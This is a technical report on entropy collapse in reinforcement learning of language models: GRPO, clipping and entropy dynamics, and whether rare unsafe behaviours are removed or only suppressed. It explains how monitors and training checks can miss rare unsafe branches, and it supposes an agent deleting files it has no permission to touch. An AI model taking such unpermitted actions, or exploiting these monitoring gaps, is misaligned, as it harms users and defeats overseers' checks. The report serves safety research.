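# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models and what happens to rare unsafe branches

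## How reinforcement learning trains a language model and what policy entropy measures

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the well-graded answers more likely and the others less likely. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, to reduce harmful output and, more recently, to improve long chains of reasoning in mathematics and code. For reasoning tasks, the grade usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a known one. Researchers call this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, and its average score on a 2024 American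 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

As reinforcement learning improves a language model, the model's choices usually become much less varied, until it writes nearly the same answer every time. Entropy measures that variety, and a sharp fall in it is called "entropy collapse". Most research on collapse concerns how it harms further learning. But the behaviors that stop appearing during training can include dangerous ones, and a behavior that no one sees any more may be gone or may only be very rare.

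### Tokens, softmax and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_a$ is the score of token $a$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

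The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) represent all possible responses to one prompt as a tree. Every node has one child for each token in the vocabulary, and each complete response is a path from the root to a leaf. A *branch* is one way a response can continue from a given point, and an unsafe branch is one that contains harmful output or a harmful action. The probability of a harmful response is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful paths. A path can be improbable even if every token on it is likely. For example, a sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 12%.

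*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The sampling program divides every score by a number $T$ before applying the softmax. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the policy's own. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, for example, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the second token's probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 710. Changing the temperature does not change the model's parameters.

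### From rollouts to an update

A *rollout* is one complete response or agent episode sampled from the policy during training. It is a single piece of text when the task is a mathematics problem, but can be a whole exchange with a computer when the model uses tools. *GrepSeek* (2026) describes training a search agent whose rollouts can take up to six turns.

Each rollout then receives a reward, which penalizes unsafe behaviour only if the scoring rule responds to it. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues added two rule-based scores of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither score depends on whether the reasoning contains something harmful. When they later trained DeepSeek-R1 for general use, they added a separate safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

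A raw reward means little without a standard of comparison, since a correct answer to an easy question is no achievement. The *advantage* supplies the standard: it measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than the average for its prompt. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the average by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$,

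$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If instead 15 succeed and one fails, the failure gets −3.87. Training therefore pushes strongly against a rare failure, but only if that failure appears among the 16 rollouts. If all the rollouts score the same, there is no difference to learn from. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one of the problems entropy collapse causes, since the advantages give the optimiser less and less information as rollouts become more alike.

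One GRPO step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts and keeps a fixed copy of the current policy.
2. The copy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; Guo and colleagues used 16 for each of 32 prompts, or 512 rollouts per step.
3. The reward rule scores every rollout.
4. The program computes the advantages within each group and gives every token of a rollout the same advantage.
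5. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, within a limit on how far each token's probability may usefully move (the clipping rule).

The updated policy then generates the next rollouts. Many versions of this training also penalize the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, though according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many RLVR programs now turn this penalty off.

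Underneath the details lies the basic *policy gradient*, the formula for the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ so as to increase the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely after prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ (here $T$ is the length of the response, not the temperature). The advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The subscript of $\mathbb{E}$, which is the important part for safety, means that the expectation is taken over responses $y$ that the policy itself produces. In the exact formula, every possible response contributes in proportion to its own probability, so a response with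 a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 1 in 10,000. No one can compute the exact formula because there are far too many possible responses. The training program instead averages over the rollouts it has, and a response absent from those rollouts adds no term to the average.

The probability of a branch can still change even if no rollout contains it. The token probabilities at each step must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others. The model also uses the same parameters in every context, so an update on one prompt changes its behaviour on many others. The term *direct penalty* refers only to a reduction in a branch's probability caused by a rollout that contained the branch and scored badly.

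### Entropy

Token-level entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s) = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For an even choice between two tokens, the entropy is $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) = 0.693$ nats. For a choice at 99% and 1%, it is $-(0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln 0.01) = 0.056$ nats. A policy that puts all its probability on one token has zero entropy, and one that spreads it evenly over 100,000 tokens has 11.5 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing among, which is 2 for the even choice and 1.06 for the 99% and 1% choice.

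*Policy entropy* is the average of this quantity over the tokens of many sampled responses. Papers average in slightly different ways, so their values are only roughly comparable. Park and colleagues average within each response first and then across responses, whereas Hao and colleagues pool all the tokens, which gives long responses more weight. Within one training run, though, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that the diversity of a model's responses rose and fell closely with its entropy.

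Rare events barely affect the average, however. Consider a point where the policy takes an unsafe turn with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise always writes the same token. The entropy there is 0.001 nats. If training cuts the probability of the unsafe turn a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, the entropy at that point falls by about 0.001 nats, too little to notice on a training chart. The average also excludes any text after the unsafe turn unless a sampled response goes there. Policy entropy describes how varied the model's common behavior is, so it can't be used alone to determine what has happened to one rare branch.

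### The chance of seeing a rare event

For that, the useful quantity is the chance that an event shows up at all. If an event has probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

When the event is a correct solution, researchers call this chance *pass@k*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting an observed success rate directly into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. A better estimate comes from taking a larger number of samples $n$, counting the $c$ successes, and computing the chance that $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ without replacement include at least one success, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$.

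The same formula serves for harmful events.

| Probability per sample | Seen in 16 samples | Seen in 64 samples | Seen in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 1.0% |

A branch with a probability of 0.0001 has a 0.64% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 64 rollouts, and a 63% chance in 10,000 samples. Deployed models can generate far more samples than that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query will produce one harmful output a day on average if it answers a million queries a day.

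How often training samples a branch depends on how many questions the branch occurs on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A bad habit that appeared in 1 of 10,000 rollouts on every kind of question, and stayed at that rate, would have appeared about 530 times. But the run went through its questions only 1.6 times, which makes about 26 rollouts per question. A branch with the same probability on one particular question, and almost no probability on others, would have had about a 0.26% chance of ever appearing. Even a large run can therefore miss nearly all behavior that depends on an unusual prompt.

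Finding no harmful samples also doesn't show that the probability of harm is zero. Nazeri and colleagues use a standard confidence interval to bound this probability. At 99% confidence, it could be as high as 7.9% after 64 clean samples and 0.05% after 10,000.

### Removed, suppressed and unsampled

Mathematically, a softmax never gives a branch a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) notes that every word in the vocabulary therefore gets some probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) makes the same point for whole strings of tokens, including strings that no ordinary encoding of a text would produce. In practice, rounding inside a computer can produce a true zero. Sampling programs can too, if they cut off the least likely tokens before drawing, but that cut-off is part of the sampling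 program, and anyone running the model can switch it off. Calling a branch "gone" therefore always requires a definition, and this report uses three terms for that purpose.

A branch is *unsampled* if it was too rare to appear in the training rollouts and so received no direct penalty. This depends on the history of the training run and cannot be determined from the branch's final probability alone. Two branches may both end with a probability of one in a million, one because training penalised it two hundred times and the other because it never came up.

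A branch is *suppressed* if its probability is low but rises again when someone changes the temperature, the opening words of the response or the prompt. For example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and observed no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

A branch is *removed* if its probability stays negligible under such changes. A test for removal has to define "negligible" and should use only settings at which the model still writes coherently, because at a high enough temperature every token becomes about equally likely and any text can return. A finding that a branch is removed is always provisional, since an untried prompt may bring it back.

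Suppose an agent begins training with a 1-in-10,000 chance, on some unusual kind of task, of deleting files it has no permission to touch. Training makes the policy far less varied, and afterwards a thousand test episodes show no deletions. Even before training, a thousand episodes would have shown none nine times in ten. The agent may have deleted files during training rollouts, scored badly, and become less likely to do so because of direct penalties. Or it may never have deleted files in the rollouts, and the probability fell only because the policy concentrated on other behaviour. In that case, whatever produces the deletions may be intact and a different prompt may bring them out, or the indirect pressure may have been as thorough as a penalty. The safety question is whether training removes rare unsafe branches or merely suppresses them when entropy collapses, and how much the answer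 depends on whether they were sampled.

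## Why entropy falls during training

Entropy usually falls early and fast. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, with nothing in the training objective to keep entropy up. On average over runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

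If collapse makes a rare branch even rarer, the branch is most likely to appear in a rollout and receive a direct penalty during the first few hundred steps. After that, the policy produces much the same answers for the rest of the run.

### The curve linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one equation fitted accuracy and entropy throughout their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

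Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $\mathcal{H}$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ equals 1, so the equation predicts a maximum accuracy of $b - a$. With the made-up values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, a policy with 0.5 nats of entropy would score 37%, one with 0.05 nats 49%, and one with zero entropy 50%. The equation therefore predicts that further training will improve accuracy very little once entropy is low.

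After fitting the equation to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also used it to predict results for the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in coding. Replacing GRPO with two other algorithms did not change the curve for a 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the ceiling depends more on the model and the data than on how the algorithm computes advantages.

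The curve fitted to accuracy and entropy doesn't establish that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at the start of training and flatten later, so each could depend only on how far training has progressed. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate form of the equation, but only for a process whose target policy earns full reward and whose learning rate follows a particular schedule. Cui and colleagues doubt that the pattern is universal, because groups using other models or data from other policies had seen entropy behave differently.

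Jin and colleagues provide a counterexample. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards higher entropy, and adjusted its strength to keep entropy near its starting value of about 0.37 nats. Accuracy on a 2024 competition kept rising and reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO, where entropy fell to 0.018 nats. Across five mathematics tests the difference was only 0.4 percentage points, so the model improved about as much without the collapse as with it. The equation of Cui and colleagues describes training without this kind of intervention.

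### The covariance rule

Cui and colleagues give a short derivation, adapted from Jiacai Liu, of why entropy falls if nobody intervenes. At a given point in a response, the policy gives each token $a$ a score $z_a$ and a probability $\pi(a)$. The derivation assumes that an update changes each score by a small amount $\Delta z_a$.

1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A token's probability therefore changes according to how its score moves compared with the average movement $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\Delta z_b$:

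$$\Delta \pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\left(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}\right)$$

2. Entropy is $-\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$. Differentiating it gives two terms:

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \Delta\pi(a) \log \pi(a) - \sum_a \Delta \pi(a)$$

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

3. Putting the expression from step 1 into what remains gives

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}\right)\log \pi(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\right)$$

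A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely.

4. The score changes depend on the training method. A *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, rather than by how much the parameters change. Under that method $\Delta z_a = \eta A(a)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(a)$ is the advantage of choosing token $a$ at this point, so

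$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\right)$$

5. For the ordinary policy gradient, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to one score is $\pi(a)\left[A(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)A(b)\right]$. Advantages average to zero under the policy, which leaves $\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$ and

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\, \pi(a)A(a)\right)$$

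Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it takes a lot of computation, but its formula is easier to interpret. Both versions of the formula assume small steps and a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. A real network shares its parameters across contexts, so the formulas only approximate its behavior.

### Three tokens

Suppose the policy is choosing among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, and the entropy is 0.802 nats. If only the common token earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Since the advantages average to zero, the covariance is just the average product:

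$$0.7(-0.357)(0.3) + 0.2(-1.609)(-0.7) + 0.1(-2.303)(-0.7) \approx +0.31$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the natural-gradient formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031 nats. Recomputing the probabilities after the update gives a fall of 0.032 nats. The same calculation works for other rewards.

| Reward rule | Cov(log π, A) | Cov(log π, πA) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for the common token only | +0.31 | +0.099 | falls |
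| +1 for the rarest token only | −0.15 | −0.032 | rises |
| −1 for the rarest token only | +0.15 | +0.032 | falls |

In general, rewarding a single token $a$ gives a natural-gradient covariance of $\pi(a)\left(\log \pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\right)$, which is positive if the token's probability exceeds $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$, or 45% here. Rewarding a token above this threshold lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy. Penalties have the opposite effect.

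A safety penalty that works on a rare token also lowers entropy. A developer who sees entropy fall can't tell from that alone whether training has lost something useful or penalised something harmful. The effect of one rare branch would be too small to see anyway, since penalising the 1-in-10,000 unsafe turn from the previous section gives a natural-gradient covariance of about 0.0009.

These covariances are averages over every token the policy could have drawn, but training updates use only the tokens it did draw. If the rarest of the three tokens earns a reward of −1, the others earn 0, and the average reward is not subtracted, an ordinary update does nothing when the policy draws one of the other two. The policy draws the rare token one time in ten, and entropy then falls by about $0.32\,\eta$, which averages out to the $0.032\,\eta$ that follows from the table. For a branch with a probability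 of 1 in 10,000, the whole penalty comes from the one draw in 10,000, on average, that produces it.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

The formula allows entropy to rise or fall. In practice it falls because a pretrained model's more likely answers also tend to be better. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single action. It shrank from a large initial value but stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the curve of entropy loss. The covariance was smaller on harder problems, where the model's most likely answers were less reliably correct.

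A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first step of one run, covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues built two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that control entropy by restricting updates on these high-covariance tokens.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the covariance formula more precisely. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six training objectives and compared successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. Because they used measured score changes, the result supports the formula in step 3 but doesn't test the further assumption that scores move in proportion to advantages, which is harder to guarantee in a network with shared parameters.

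According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), updates with positive advantages tend to lower entropy and updates with negative advantages tend to raise it. The effect of a penalty depends on which token receives it. A policy mostly samples its common tokens, so most penalties fall on those and spread probability out. Penalties on rare tokens lower entropy, as in the three-token example and as Yu and colleagues also point out, but they make up a small share of the updates.

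Jin and colleagues tested the role of positive advantages by training on only some of the tokens. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats in a run that used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 nats, well above the starting value, in a run that used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Rewarding successful outputs therefore drives the collapse, at least in mathematics training on this model. Jin and colleagues used this result to develop Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which controls entropy by changing how much weight positive-advantage tokens get in training.

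Their analysis also covers tokens the policy did not draw. When a drawn token has a positive advantage, its score rises and the score of every other token falls in proportion to that token's own probability. When the drawn token has a negative advantage, the other scores rise. An unsafe token that was not drawn can therefore lose or gain probability because of the drawn token's advantage, and neither change depends on whether the undrawn token is unsafe.

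### What speeds up the fall

GRPO programs often split a batch of rollouts into smaller portions and update the model after each one. Researchers call the later updates *off-policy* because they train the model on responses that an earlier version generated. Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch and kept the clipping limits fixed.

| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
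|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% |

Increasing the number of updates from one to four cut the final entropy by 85% and improved test accuracy by less than one point. Rewards on the training problems rose more. Extra updates speed up the change in entropy, whether it is falling or rising. With a looser upper clipping limit, entropy rose during training, and more updates made it rise faster.

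*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that more gradient steps per batch sped up entropy collapse and generally hurt test performance. Larger batches or groups had little effect on entropy. Larger groups give a rare branch more chances to appear at each step, but on this evidence they don't slow the narrowing of the policy.

Entropy falls further when the training data is repetitive. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of a 17,000-problem dataset, some chosen at random and others chosen by clustering to be less varied. Entropy ended lower with smaller subsets, and at every size but one it ended lower with the less varied subset. Test accuracy fell much less, and a model trained on about 600 problems was about as accurate as one trained on the full set. A developer judging by accuracy would therefore see little wrong with the small dataset, even though the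 model's outputs would be less varied and its training rollouts would have visited fewer of the unusual contexts where a rare branch might occur.

Collapse also makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, the model Jin and colleagues studied generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. Deliberately lowering entropy made this overconfidence worse, and adding an entropy bonus reduced it. A monitoring system that treats low token probabilities as a sign of trouble would therefore be less reliable in a collapsed model, because the model would give its mistakes nearly the same probabilities as its correct answers.

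### When rollouts stop disagreeing

As the policy narrows, more and more groups of sampled answers receive identical rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a GRPO run that had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps and whose test score stopped improving at about the same point.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar sequence in a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. The agent repeated its habitual queries and first-guess answers, the rollouts in each group became alike, and learning stalled. Nothing crashed and the reward could still look acceptable, so there was little outward sign that exploration had stopped. This is a single run, and Verma logged only the endpoints of the entropy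 curve, but the account fits the mechanism.

Sometimes the cycle starts before reinforcement learning does. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO after 5.8 passes of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO, its token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats and its success rate on a single attempt fell from 8.5% to 2.0%. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight independent rollouts would contain only failures 85% of the time. With so little signal, leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, can degrade the model further. The model later partly recovered. A DeepSeek model under the same GRPO settings kept producing groups with both successes and failures, so the cycle never began.

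A stalled policy writes nearly the same thing each time, so a rare unsafe rollout has little chance to appear. The policy also no longer receives rewards or penalties, so training doesn't correct a bad behavior that every rollout shares.

### Collapse and ordinary convergence

A model that learns the right answer should become more certain of it, so falling entropy isn't by itself a sign of failure. No single entropy value separates failure from success either. Verma's search agent stalled at 0.070 nats, while the four-update model of Jin and colleagues had the best average accuracy in the table above with an entropy of 0.018 nats. Verma also describes runs in which useful improvement accompanied low entropy. In a later version of the search agent, entropy fell gradually from about 0.73 towards 0.64 nats while accuracy on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points. Each set had only about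 36 questions, though, so those gains amount to roughly three and two more correct answers.

Yu and colleagues show why the total is ambiguous. They split the entropy of a policy's complete responses into three parts:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + p_-\,H(Y \mid \text{incorrect})$$

Here $Y$ is the response, $R$ records whether it is correct, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect response. One policy could always answer correctly, using either of two methods equally often. Another could give one correct response half the time and one wrong response the other half. Both would have an entropy of 0.693 nats. If training moved a varied policy to either of these, the final entropy would be the same, so it can't be used to tell whether training kept two good methods or kept an error.

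In one study, incorrect responses had higher average token entropy than correct ones. Comparisons of responses to the same questions showed this difference at all 12 points examined, although at two of them it was within the margin of error. Some of the usual fall in entropy can therefore come from the model making fewer mistakes, which is ordinary learning and need not make the model lose any of its correct methods.

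In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assess a running experiment by looking at entropy together with results. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could make up to 75 rounds of tool calls per episode. Long episodes magnify small changes in the variety of an agent's choices. If an agent has a 5% chance of departing from its usual course at each of 75 turns, about 98% of episodes contain a departure, compared with about 7% if the chance is 0.1%. An early choice can also determine which sources the agent ever sees, so if that choice becomes nearly deterministic, the agent rarely sees the sources that other choices lead to.

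Tang and colleagues diagnose collapse when both of the following hold for several checks in a row:

$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

$\bar{H}_u$ is the recent average entropy at update $u$, $\bar{a}_u$ is the recent average score for the agent's answers, and $w$ is the number of updates between the two readings. The thresholds $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ set what counts as a sharp fall in entropy and a flat score. If entropy falls while answers improve, the program treats the fall as learning and continues.

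When the test detected collapse, they restored the policy and the optimiser from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy recovered, and the restarted run did better on validation questions than the original continuation, so the model could improve beyond its original plateau. But this was a single run and both settings changed together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The final agent also scored higher when allowed more tool rounds, with 42.3% at 75 rounds and 35.7% at 50.

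The test would miss a rare unsafe branch, because such a branch barely affects average entropy and changes the average answer score only if it appears often enough and leads to worse answers. A run could pass as healthy convergence even if an unsafe branch was never sampled. Restoring old parameters also undoes the effect of any penalties that training applied after the checkpoint. If the agent had tried an unsafe action at step 22 and scored badly, the restored policy would no longer reflect that penalty. The stronger entropy bonus would then raise the probability of unlikely tokens, whether they led to a new search strategy or back to the unsafe action.

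## Asymmetric clipping and the probability of rare tokens

GRPO's clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can usefully move a token's probability. Rare tokens reach the upper limit much sooner than common ones, so the rule contributes to entropy collapse. Many developers now loosen that limit to keep entropy up. The lower limit matters at least as much for safety, because it restricts how far a batch can lower the probability of a rare unsafe token.

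### The clipped objective

Clipping keeps the policy close to the older version that wrote the rollouts. GRPO inherited the rule from an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization. For each token in a rollout, the program computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the rollout was written:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

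The optimiser then tries to increase the average over all tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the two bounds with the nearer bound. Both $\varepsilon$ values default to 0.2, which puts the bounds at 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of the token on the update |
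|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | Pushes its own probability up |
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | None (zero gradient) |
| Negative | Above $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | Pushes its own probability down |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | None (zero gradient) |

In the two cases with no effect, the objective stays flat as the token's probability moves further. Jin and colleagues show that the gradient then vanishes for the score of every token at that position, including those the policy did not draw. So once a rewarded token has passed its bound, it also stops lowering the probabilities of the other tokens.

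The minimum in the formula allows updates to correct tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token has a positive advantage, but updates from other tokens have cut its ratio to 0.7. The clipped term is flat there and would give no gradient, but the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the token's probability can still rise again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) got extremely bad results when they left out the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*.

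Every ratio equals 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping can't act until the second update. Entropy also fell in the run where Jin and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping can't be the only cause of collapse.

### Why equal bounds hold back rare tokens

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (March 2025) described a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that raises the upper clipping bound. Their reason is that with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because its bound, 1.08, exceeds 1. In their runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

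More generally, *BandPO* (2026) notes that a fixed ratio bound lets a probability rise only in proportion to its current value, so the permitted rise approaches zero for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability above 83% cannot reach a ratio of 1.2.

The tokens that hit the bound are mostly ordinary. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that clipping blocked most often in rewarded responses, 50 steps into training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Many are digits, symbols and words such as "the", but the list also includes "Wait", "Instead" and "Or", which can redirect a line of reasoning.

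The remedy in *DAPO*, called *clip-higher*, raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds over batches. If every batch rewarded the token and moved it exactly to the bound, its probability would climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches under the old bound and 16 under the new one.

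Entropy fell quickly with equal bounds, and some groups of responses became nearly identical. Raising the upper bound (clip-higher) kept entropy higher and made the samples more varied, but had a modest effect on accuracy. Plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Ignoring responses that ran past the length limit raised this to 36%, adding clip-higher raised it to 38%, and three further changes brought it to 50%. Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained, which is less than one question on a 30-question test. Because the changes were added one after another, its contribution might have been different in another order.

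Other groups found a similar effect on entropy. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems steadily lost entropy with equal clipping bounds and did poorly on test tasks. With $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28, entropy rose and test accuracy improved greatly. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used 0.4 for a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after finding that, of the values they tried, it gave the best validation results.

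### The theorem on the two bounds

Park and colleagues explain why the two bounds have opposite effects: clipping positive-advantage updates lowers entropy, and clipping negative-advantage updates raises it. They extend the covariance rule from the previous section. Let $S(a) = -\log \pi(a) - \mathcal{H}$, which is positive for any token rarer than the threshold $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$. Under the natural policy gradient, and leaving out a factor for how often rollouts visit the point in question, one update changes entropy by

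$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx \eta\Big(-\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi, A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,S\,\mathbf{1}_{\rho < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,S\,\mathbf{1}_{\rho > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}\big]\Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its subscript condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the covariance rule without clipping. The second covers penalties that the lower bound cancels, and the third covers rewards that the upper bound cancels. If the tokens past the bounds are rare, $S$ is positive for them, so the second term raises entropy and the third lowers it.

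In the three-token example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewarding only the rarest token raised entropy by about $0.15\,\eta$. If that token is already past the upper bound, clipping cancels $0.135\,\eta$ of the rise. If the token is penalized instead, entropy falls by $0.15\,\eta$, and clipping at the lower bound cancels $0.135\,\eta$ of the fall. Clipping removes an update to a rare token in both cases, so its effect on entropy depends on the sign of that update.

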